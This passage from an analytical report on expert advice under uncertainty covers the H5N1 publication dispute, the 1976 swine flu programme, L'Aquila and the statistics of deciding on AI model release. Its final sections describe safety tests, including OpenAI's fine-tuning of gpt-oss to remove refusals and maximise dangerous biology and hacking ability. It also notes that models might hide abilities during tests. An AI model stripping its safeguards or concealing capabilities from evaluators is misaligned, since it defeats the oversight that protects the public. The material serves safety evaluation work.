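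The board also learned, at its meeting on 29 and 30 March, that the secure system did not exist. Francis Collins, NIH's director, told members that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws made it impossible to set one up quickly. Withholding the details might also endanger a 2011 WHO agreement, reached after years of debate, under which countries share flu samples. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw redaction as a refusal to share health information. The NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) states more cautiously that officials had not yet found a secure system and were still looking. Scientific American reported that, in practice, members could recommend only publishing everything or publishing nothing.

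They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper, which involved a less dangerous virus, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would not enable misuse in the near term, because the virus did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the virus had both properties. All of them had read the same manuscript and heard the same scientist answer questions for two hours, yet they disagreed about what the experiment had found.

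They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority hoped that health officials could watch for similar changes in wild viruses. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve in other ways, and that existing surveillance was too slow to detect a highly transmissible one before it spread.

Some members probably voted for publication the second time because they had lowered their estimate of the danger. But Keim and several colleagues said afterwards that they would still have preferred to publish with restricted access to some of the data. In his written evidence to the Senate, *Testimony of Dr. Paul S. Keim*, Keim (2012) added that the members who voted for publication "were clearly still troubled by this research". The result alone did not show how much of the reversal came from new evidence about the virus and how much from losing the option the board liked best. The board could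 have made this clear by voting separately on how dangerous the details were and on what to do without a secure system.

### The charge that officials arranged the outcome

Osterholm voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. On 12 April he wrote to NIH that its staff had set an agenda "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". The letter soon leaked, and *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) described it in detail in CIDRAP News, which is published by the centre Osterholm directs. He thought officials had cared more about getting the government out of an awkward position than about weighing the risks and benefits, but said he was not suggesting a sinister motive.

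Osterholm cited the list of speakers as evidence. Members heard from Fouchier, Kawaoka and a researcher who worked with both of them. Osterholm said they did not hear from a disinterested expert on whether people with modest skills could repeat the work, or from anyone who tracked H5N1 in the field and could have told them whether the data would be useful there.

Amy Patterson, the NIH official he had written to, denied the charge point by point, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). Her staff had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comment on it from Osterholm, and no suggestion of other speakers. She wrote that a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance, that Osterholm had presented some of the missing views himself, and that the board's own members were impartial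 experts.

Osterholm did not show that officials meant to steer the vote, but the complaint about balance is valid even if they did not. Keim conceded to the senators that the witness list was biased, because the main speakers wanted their work published. He thought experienced scientists could allow for this, and the long questioning of Fouchier supports him. But even hard questions that correct a witness's exaggerations cannot supply what an absent witness would have said. David Relman, a microbiologist who voted with the minority, also complained that he had too little time to assess new data that had not yet been peer reviewed.

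The members had even less chance to check what the intelligence services told them. In a classified briefing, officials said that publication would add little risk and that withholding the details would have serious political consequences. Keim told the Senate committee that this had a "great effect" on members' decisions, although they had to take it "on faith" because the supporting evidence was classified above the level of the briefing. Osterholm called the briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, partly because it did not cover careless scientists who might repeat the work in unsafe laboratories. Patterson replied that many members had found it thorough. As with the agriculture ministry's forecast of BSE cases, the advisers relied on a judgement that only the people who made it could check.

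NIH also funded some board members' research. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who favoured publishing both papers, admitted he had wondered whether members might lose their grants if they voted against publication, though he said he followed his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of revenge "preposterous". He may well have been right, but if members have to wonder about revenge, outsiders have a reason to discount their advice.

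On 19 April NIH's director and the health secretary accepted the new recommendations. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (Collins, 2012) gave the 12–6 vote but not the minority's reasons. The board had written both that the data "may benefit" public health, an idea it said needed more research, and that the data "will help" officials prepare for outbreaks. Collins kept only the more confident version and wrote of "clear value", much as British ministers had kept only the reassuring sentence about BSE.

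Both papers appeared in 2012, and no outbreak is known to have come from them. The debate has since moved from whether to publish such research to whether to do it. In July 2026 the US government ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which includes some experiments that make pathogens more transmissible. The virologist and long-standing critic Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, reads the ban as covering work like the two ferret studies. Specialists quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warned that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026), borderline projects can still be funded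 if they pass several reviews, including one by an independent third party. Keim had asked for this kind of outside review ("external eyes") in 2012.

### A vaccine for a pandemic that never came

In February 1976 doctors investigated a flu outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One young soldier had died and several others had fallen ill with a virus that resembled one found in pigs. Scientists thought it was related to the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and few people under fifty had any immunity to it. Blood tests suggested that it had infected about 200 recruits, so it could pass between people. No experiment could show whether it would spread beyond the base.

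The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, consulted its vaccine advisers in March. The advisers could not rule out a pandemic, and manufacturers had to start soon to have doses ready by the autumn. David Sencer, the CDC's director, wrote a memorandum recommending vaccination for the whole population. On 24 March President Gerald Ford met a panel of prominent scientists, including Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the polio vaccines. He announced the programme the same day.

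The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg later studied the decision for the government in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). They found that Ford's advisers had presented whether to make the vaccine and whether to use it as a single choice. Manufacturers had to begin in the spring, but the government could have stored the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus reappeared before deciding whether to inject it.

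Supporters of immediate vaccination replied that flu could spread across the country faster than clinics could vaccinate people. This was a good argument against waiting for a large outbreak at home, but a weaker one against reviewing the plan in late summer, by which time no sign of the virus had appeared in the southern hemisphere's flu season. Sabin himself came to favour a stockpile.

Neustadt and Fineberg also found that nobody had pressed the experts to say how likely a pandemic was. An adviser who put the chance at 2% and one who put it at 20% could both call a pandemic "possible". A president who hears that a repeat of 1918 is possible, and that a vaccine could prevent it, can hardly refuse a vaccination programme, even if the chance is small.

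Vaccination began on 1 October, after Congress had agreed to make the federal government liable for injury claims that insurers would not cover. By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and there had been no further outbreak. But doctors had begun to report that some of those vaccinated had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis from which most patients recover but some die. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. The CDC later estimated that there was about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 among 40 million. A trial with 5,000 volunteers would have had a one-in-twenty chance of producing even one extra case.

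Preventing a pandemic like that of 1918 would have justified a few hundred cases of paralysis. But no pandemic came, and the case for vaccination weakened with each month that passed without a new outbreak. Officials had not set a date for reviewing the programme or decided what evidence would make them scale it back. Neustadt and Fineberg considered this lack of preparation one of the central mistakes. The programme continued until the vaccine itself appeared to be hurting people.

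Thirty years later Sencer still defended the decision, writing with a former colleague that when lives are at stake it is better to overreact than to do too little. That principle supports making the vaccine in the spring much more strongly than it supports injecting it in December.

### Reassurance before the meeting in L'Aquila

Small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, in central Italy, for months before spring 2009. A laboratory technician was alarming people with predictions based on radon gas, a method that seismologists do not accept. The Civil Protection Department, the national emergency agency, called its expert commission on major risks to a meeting in the city on 31 March. In a phone call that police recorded for an unrelated investigation, the department's head described the meeting as a media operation to calm the public.

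The experts could not predict a large earthquake. They could describe how likely one was, but this was awkward to explain, because a run of small tremors raises the chance of a large earthquake but usually leaves it low. If the chance on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000 and the tremors make it a hundred times greater, it rises to 1 in 1,000. "A large earthquake is unlikely" and "the danger is a hundred times greater than usual" are then both true, and a family deciding whether to sleep outdoors needs to hear both.

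In a television interview before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was wrong, because it takes about a thousand magnitude 4 earthquakes to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6. In the meeting, the experts said that a large earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule one out. They did not publicly correct what De Bernardinis had said in their name.

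On the night of 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that families who would once have gone outside after a strong tremor had stayed in bed because of the reassurance. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The judge faulted the seven for assessing the risk superficially and misleading the public about it, though many foreign reports described the verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later.

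The acquittals settled who was criminally responsible, but they did not make the scientists' silence good practice. The scientists had six days to publish a short correction. They may have thought explaining the risk to the public was the department's job, and formally it was, but the department had already explained it badly.

### Framing, drafting and review

| | H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | L'Aquila, 2009 |
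|---|---|---|---|
| **Unknown** | Whether the virus would spread between people, and who might misuse the details | Whether the virus would spread beyond one army base | Whether a large earthquake would follow the tremors |
| **Advisers** | A standing board that NIH ran | CDC's vaccine committee and a presidential panel | The national commission on major risks |
| **Officials' part** | Chose the speakers and could not offer secure access | Combined making the vaccine with injecting it | Announced a conclusion before the meeting |
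| **Reversal** | After four months, by 12 votes to 6 on one paper | After eleven weeks of vaccination, when cases of paralysis appeared | None before the earthquake |
| **Later judgement** | Still disputed | No point of review built in | Scientists acquitted, official's conviction upheld |

In both American cases, the available options strongly influenced the outcome. Ford's advisers never offered him a separate choice about storing the vaccine, and the biosecurity board's preferred option became unavailable. Advisers can protect themselves by asking which parts of a decision can wait, and by recording what they would have recommended if they had had the missing option.

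The experts in L'Aquila had no agreed text that residents could compare with the official's words. A text helps only if it is clear, as the biosecurity board's mixed wording about benefits shows. If advisers write the public summary themselves before any official speaks, readers can at least check the official version against it.

A fixed date for review would have helped in 1976, but a review can also mislead. When the biosecurity board reconsidered its advice on the H5N1 papers, most of the speakers favoured one answer. Whoever plans a review has to find people who will argue for keeping the original decision as well as people who want to change it.

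These lessons come from a biased sample, because people remember the three cases, like BSE, for a failure or a public quarrel. Suppose 60% of notorious failures had no review date. If 60% of all advisory decisions also lack one, the omission made no difference. If only 20% lack one, decisions without a review date fail six times as often as the rest. We cannot tell which is true from the failures alone.

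Knowing how a case ended also affects which parts of it look like mistakes. If the Fort Dix virus had spread across the country that winter, historians would probably praise Sencer's memorandum for its decisiveness, and few would notice that it contained no date for review.

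## The theory of deciding without a decisive test

Sencer had to write his memorandum without knowing how the Fort Dix outbreak would end. It is fairer to judge advisers by how well they reasoned from the evidence they had than by the outcome. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have worked out much of what good reasoning involves when no test can settle the question. The arithmetic is mostly simple, and most of the difficulty lies in the assumptions behind it.

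### What a clean record can prove

Suppose testers spend 1,000 hours trying to get round a model's safeguards and never succeed. If their true rate of success were *r* per hour, then

chance of a clean record = e^(−1,000 × *r*).

At a rate of 3 per 1,000 hours, the chance of a clean record over 1,000 hours is e^(−3), or about 5%. A higher rate would produce a clean record even less often, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 3 per 1,000 hours.

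Under the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this to doctors in 1983 in "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues did the same in 1995 for surgeons who were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*.

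Attackers may spend far more time than the testers did. If they spend 100,000 hours, a rate of 3 per 1,000 hours means about 300 successful attacks. The clean record is equally consistent with no successful attacks, so 300 is an upper limit.

The limit holds only if the rate stays constant and the testers resemble the attackers, and neither is likely. Attackers share their tricks, so the first success makes others easier, and some will be more skilled or more patient than the testers. The hours must also be independent of one another. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, has run only one trial. Testers must also notice any failure that occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked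 for harm before giving any weight to a count of zero.

An upper limit can also be much too pessimistic. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for X-ray images that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old dye. If doctors had good reason to expect the two dyes to be similar, a better estimate of the new risk would be about 0.02%.

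Caution about one number can lead to a less cautious decision. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disease was 1.8% when calculated with the highest false-alarm rate that the rule of three allowed, but 5.3% with the best estimate of that rate. Winkler and colleagues conclude that experts should report everything they know about a risk instead of a single worst case. Their advice works best when there is a well-understood predecessor, like the old dye. A new frontier model may differ from its predecessor in the very abilities that worry the advisers.

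Without such background knowledge, testing cannot establish very high reliability in any reasonable time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 1% chance of lasting another 100,000. Aviation rules allow less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first need to see the program run for a billion hours without failing, which would take about 114,000 years.

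A developer can shorten the testing by running many copies of a model at once. A hundred thousand copies would complete a billion hours in about fourteen months. But those hours would cover only the situations the developer thought to create, and a harm that takes years to appear would not appear any sooner.

A developer's past success also gives limited reassurance. Littlewood and Strigini show that, for an observer with no other knowledge, the probability of success on the next attempt after *n* successes in *n* attempts is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten harmless releases therefore justify a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the eleventh will be harmless. An adviser who wants to claim 99.9% has to base most of that confidence on other evidence, such as an understanding of how the system works.

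Two newer methods extract more information from the same tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. It builds on Alan Turing's wartime idea that if many kinds of failure have appeared exactly once, many more are probably still undiscovered. If 12 kinds have each appeared once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. Developers tend to check such figures repeatedly and stop testing when one looks good, which makes an ordinary confidence limit invalid. The new method gives a limit that remains valid however often they check.

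*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses near misses. Its method measures how probable a bad answer was for each test question, even if the model did not give one, and extrapolates from the highest probabilities to millions of questions. Both methods need test questions that represent later use, or that differ from it in a known way. Neither measures how much damage a failure would do, so a 0.1% chance of a new kind of failure could be a chance of misnaming a file or of deleting a hospital database.

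### How far a clean test should move an adviser

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change a probability. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are hazardous. An adviser who knows nothing else about a model starts from a 10% probability that it is hazardous (the prior). Suppose also that a test catches 60% of the hazardous models and never raises a false alarm. It passes the other 40 hazardous models and all 900 harmless ones. A pass therefore lowers the probability that a model is hazardous from 10% to 4.3% (40 out of 940).

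If the test catches only 20% of hazardous models, 80 of the 980 that pass are hazardous, or 8.2%. The adviser learns very little from such a test, however much work went into it. The absence of human BSE cases in 1989 was even weaker evidence.

Advisers therefore need to know what share of hazardous models a test would catch. Kaur, who works for the research arm of a security company, recommends trying the test on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models, she writes, but almost never publish how well their tests detect them. Even a good score would overstate the test's reliability if the new model can recognise a test and hide what it can do.

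The share of harmless models that fail the test matters just as much. Suppose a team of attackers defeats 90% of hazardous models and 10% of harmless ones. If it fails against a new model, the probability that the model is hazardous falls from 10% to 1.2%. If the team instead defeats 90% of hazardous models and 85% of harmless ones, its failure lowers the probability only to 6.9%, because it defeats both kinds of model at similar rates.

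A clean result is also more informative about common harms than about rare ones. Kaur calculated what an adviser learns from 520 test questions without a harmful answer. The result cuts the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 200 by a factor of about 14, but it cuts the odds that the rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by less than a quarter. She concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms and far too small for rare catastrophes. Her harm rates are assumptions, since few developers have published measurements, but the difference between the two cases is large enough to hold under different assumptions.

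A second test helps only if it can catch what the first missed. If it also catches 60% and is independent of the first, it would reduce the remaining 4.3% to 1.7%, but if both tests overlook the same models, the figure stays at 4.3%. A model that conceals an ability will probably conceal it in both tests.

Advisers may also start from different priors. After the same clean result from the 60% test, an adviser who started at 1% ends at 0.4%, and one who started at 30% ends at nearly 15%. Both may think the result supports their view. If a committee reports its members' priors, readers can see whether the members disagree about the test or started from different beliefs.

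### Waiting, withdrawing and learning

With a probability of 4.3%, the best decision still depends partly on whether the developer can undo it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, showed that being able to decide later can be valuable in itself. They studied decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land, but the same reasoning applies to publishing model weights.

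Suppose a model would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 5% chance that it is hazardous, and everyone will know by the end of the first period. A hazardous model causes a loss of 1,000 if the developer has published the weights, but only 100 if the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after one period. The expected values are:

- publish the weights now: 20 − 5% × 1,000 = −30
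- wait for the answer, then publish if the model is safe: 95% × 10 = 9.5
- host the model now, and withdraw it if it is hazardous: 10 + 95% × 10 − 5% × 100 = 14.5

The ranking changes with the chance of a hazard, *p*. Publishing beats waiting only if 20 − 1,000*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be below about 1%. Hosting beats waiting for values of *p* up to 10%.

| Chance of hazard | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
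|---|---|---|---|
| **Publish the weights now** | 15 | −30 | −180 |
| **Host now, withdraw if hazardous** | 19.45 | 14.5 | −2 |
| **Wait, learn the answer, then decide** | 9.95 | 9.5 | 8 |
| **Wait, learn nothing, then publish or give up** | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is valuable here because the developer learns from it. If the developer learns nothing in the first period, it faces the same 5% risk with only one period of benefit left. Publishing would then be worth 10 − 50 = −40, so the best choice is never to publish, which is worth 0. At 0.5%, waiting without learning only loses the first period's benefit. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of guidance for governments on cost–benefit analysis, also concludes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. A committee that recommends a pause should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn.

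Economists call the difference in value between waiting with and without learning the quasi-option value. At a 5% risk, it is 9.5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, corrected a common misunderstanding about it. The chance to learn always counts in favour of waiting, but other considerations can outweigh it. At a 0.5% risk, for example, the quasi-option value is still 4.95, but publishing immediately is worth 15 and waiting only 9.95.

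The example also assumes that the answer will be right. Suppose instead that the developer spends the first period on a test that gives no false alarms but misses some hazardous models. At a 5% risk, the test has to catch at least 81% of hazardous models before publishing after a clean result is worth more than giving up. The 60% test would not be good enough, so the developer would gain little by waiting for it.

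Sometimes a developer can learn about a model's hazards only by releasing it. Fisher and Hanemann contrast the search for oil off California, where a company has to drill to find out what is there, with research on rare plants, which scientists can do without clearing the forest. Researchers can study a model's hidden abilities in the laboratory, so those are more like the plants, but finding out how millions of people will use it is more like drilling. If only release can provide the answer, the argument for waiting becomes an argument for a small release, provided that the developer can learn enough from it.

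The benefit of a small release also depends on somebody noticing the harm. The value of 14.5 for hosting assumes that the developer always finds the hazard in time. If monitoring fails, the loss is 1,000, the same as with published weights. Hosting is better than waiting for a conclusive answer only if monitoring succeeds at least 89% of the time, and below 67% the developer would do better not to release the model. These percentages come from invented numbers, but an adviser can repeat the calculation with real estimates to see which estimate the recommendation depends on.

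Later economists asked whether the argument still holds when people can choose how much to commit instead of all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than many had thought, but can fail when people are very reluctant to exchange benefits now for benefits later. Delay may also do permanent harm. In the OECD's example of climate policy, waiting for better science avoids wasted investment but allows irreversible warming.

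### The precautionary principle and its critics

Calculating an expected value requires probabilities, and advisers on a new hazard may not trust any estimate they could give. Many governments and campaigners have turned to precautionary principles instead. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This rules out one excuse for inaction but doesn't require any particular action. A group of scientists and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, in 1998 went further, saying that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

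The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. In 1976, precaution against a pandemic meant vaccinating the whole population, while precaution against side effects meant vaccinating nobody. Suppose publishing an AI model could cause a loss of 1,000, and withholding it could leave a flaw unrepaired that causes hospitals an equal loss. A rule against any action that might lead to such a loss forbids both. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice some dangers, usually new or vivid ones, and overlook others.

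Defenders have replied by narrowing the principle. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome only when they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept. He also required the threats to be realistic, so that arbitrary fears would not count.

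In the two-period example, the worst outcome is −980 for publishing, −90 for hosting and 0 for waiting, so Gardiner's rule would favour waiting. But if the model could speed up medical research, people may care a lot about the extra benefits, and then the rule does not apply. The rule applies more naturally to a choice between hosting a model and publishing its weights. If hosting already provides most of the benefits, choosing it over publishing gives up little and avoids the worst loss.

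Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, answered Sunstein's objection more directly. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), he argued that the harms a precaution would cause have to meet the same standard of evidence as the danger it is meant to prevent. If a plausible mechanism is enough evidence to restrict a model, it is also enough to count a harm that the restriction would cause. The principle gives clear advice when only one option carries a catastrophe that meets this standard. If both do, it gives none, and Sunstein's objection stands.

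Sunstein himself accepted special precautions against catastrophes, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They agree that a remote possibility of disaster does not settle a case when the alternative has dangers too. They still disagree about how far to trust rough probabilities, and the answer differs from one hazard to another. Experts may have reasonable grounds for estimating how often users will misuse a hosted model, but hardly any for estimating whether a model will resist shutdown.

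### Who decides that the evidence is enough

When a committee calls a model "safe enough", it judges both the evidence and the consequences of being wrong. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid judging consequences. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner contrasted a claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison with a claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The claim about the drug needs stronger evidence because a mistake could kill someone. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis, or rejecting a true one, inductive risk.

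How low the probability of a hazard must be to justify release depends on how one values the two possible mistakes. Let *L* be the loss from releasing a hazardous model divided by the loss from needlessly delaying a safe one. Release makes sense only if the probability of a hazard is below 1/(1 + *L*), which is about 9% if *L* is 10 and about 1% if *L* is 100. In the two-period example, publishing a hazardous model loses 980 more than waiting, and delaying a safe one loses 10, so *L* is 98 and the threshold is again about 1%.

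After the clean result that left a 4.3% chance of a hazard, an adviser with an *L* of 10 would release the model and one with an *L* of 100 would not, even though they agree about every fact. An adviser who says only that 4.3% is "acceptable" is implying, perhaps without realising it, that a hazardous release is less than about 22 times as bad as a needless delay.

Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that the same batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single verdict could suit every use. AI models also have many uses, and a probability of safety that justifies a trial with a hundred vetted researchers may not justify publishing the weights.

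Rudner had anticipated this answer, and said that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the claim that the probability is correct. The philosopher Heather Douglas made the objection more practical in 2000, using studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which contained tumours. Classifying borderline slides as tumours made a false alarm more likely, but reduced the chance of missing a real danger. Pathologists made these choices before anyone calculated a probability. Evaluators of AI models make similar choices when they decide whether a partly useful answer about a pathogen counts as dangerous.

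Jeffrey's proposal is still the better starting point for an advisory body because it keeps most of the judgement about consequences visible. Douglas's objection means that the body should also explain its borderline choices and, if possible, show how different choices would change the result. When experts cannot agree on a number, they can give a range, but a range of 1% to 10% includes both thresholds above, so somebody still has to choose how to act on it.

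In practice, that choice often takes the form of a burden of proof. A model with a 4.3% risk can be released under a rule that allows release unless someone shows that the model is probably hazardous, but not under a rule that forbids release unless the developer shows that the risk is below 1%. When a hazard cannot be tested, neither side can prove its case, so whoever sets the burden of proof largely decides the outcome in advance.

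Developers' own rules already put the burden of proof on those who say a model is safe when they treat it as dangerous because the company "cannot rule out" an ability. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, does the same. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that relies on an "inability argument", which claims that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer has to provide evidence that the model lacks certain dangerous abilities, and test results that show none are weak evidence unless the tests would catch most models that have them.

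A burden of proof can also be impossible to meet. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks a hazardous release is 100 times as bad as a delay and who starts from even odds. To tell a harm rate of 1 in 100 from half that rate, the regulator needs 915 test questions with no harmful results. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs more than 92,000. If catastrophic failures are rarer still, requiring this proof amounts to a ban unless the regulator accepts other kinds of evidence. A ban may be right, but the regulator should choose it deliberately.

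The burden of proof depends on how people value different harms, and technical experts have no special authority over that. Advisers can explain what each choice of burden would mean, but a board, minister or legislature that will answer for the consequences should make the choice. It should preferably do so before anyone knows which model will be affected, because executives who set the burden after seeing the results can choose one that their model happens to meet.

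### When several developers decide separately

All of this assumes one decision-maker. Often several developers have similar models, and the public will face the hazard if any one of them releases its model. The most optimistic developer then decides for everybody, though each may be careful and well-meaning. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose that releasing a model of this kind would do more harm than good, and that five developers judge this separately, each with a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release. The chance that at least one will do so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten developers it is 65%.

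To keep the overall chance at 10%, each of the five would have to cut its own chance of error to about 2%. They could instead agree to follow the majority. If their errors are independent, the chance that three or more are wrong is less than 1%. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group in a way like this, even if they remain convinced they are right.

Relying on agreement among developers also has weaknesses. If all five use the same flawed test, they will tend to be wrong together. This makes the curse milder, since extra developers add few new mistakes, but a vote also corrects far fewer errors. Requiring every developer's consent creates the opposite problem, because a single mistaken refusal can block a safe model. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a safe model, the group will block it 41% of the time. Competitors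 may also have a commercial interest in agreeing that a rival's product is too dangerous.

Developers often argue that restraint is pointless because somebody else will release a similar model anyway. In the example, one developer's restraint still prevents the harm 66% of the time, because that is the chance that the other four also hold back. With twenty others, the figure falls to 12%. An adviser who hears this argument should ask how many others could release such a model and how likely each is to do it. If several of them have already had the chance and declined, the adviser should find out why. They may have had commercial reasons or seen a danger that this developer missed.

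## What safety tests of AI models can and cannot tell an adviser

Developers and government testers rarely publish what share of hazardous models their tests would catch. But they do describe how they ran their tests, and an adviser can often tell from the design whether a result is likely to overstate or understate the hazard. The most informative tests of 2025 and 2026 deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that go beyond their instructions.

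### Novices in a laboratory

Most biological tests ask a model questions, and leading models now outscore experts on several of them. A human uplift trial measures more directly what people can do with the answers. Researchers give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare what the two groups achieve.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed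 their samples did not know which group had produced them. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core series: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus of a type common in gene therapy.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small for an adviser to conclude that AI gives novices no uplift. The researchers had expected about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

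Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The researchers added this analysis after they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

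An adviser can fairly conclude that models from mid-2025 did not make most novices competent in eight weeks, and that a very large average effect was unlikely. How much a factor of 1.4 matters depends on how many people would try and how many would succeed without a model. An adviser cannot learn that from the trial, partly because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

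The trial is also a rare check on the question-and-answer tests that developers use as proxies. The models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often gave wrong sequences and reagents, which a novice may not recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Experts write the test questions in technical language and can spot a bad answer, so a high score overstated what these novices could get from the same model. The overstatement may be smaller for a trained biologist, who might correct the errors. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so they may not have got all the help available. However, participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

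The trial was published in February 2026, but its evidence was already old. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last week, so most of their work relied on models from before that summer. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make fewer errors in analysing sequences, one of the participants' main difficulties. They warn that their results "may not be appropriate" as an estimate of the worst case. For a model released in late 2026, the trial provides a baseline and a method to repeat, but no direct evidence.

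### Training a model for misuse before publishing it

A developer about to publish a model's weights has to worry more about the most capable attackers than about the average novice. Developers of earlier open-weight models often reported how reliably the released version refused dangerous requests. But attackers can train the refusals away, so before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried training the model as an attacker would.

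Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, suitable data and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing harmful requests, and then to do as well as possible on tests of dangerous biology and hacking. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

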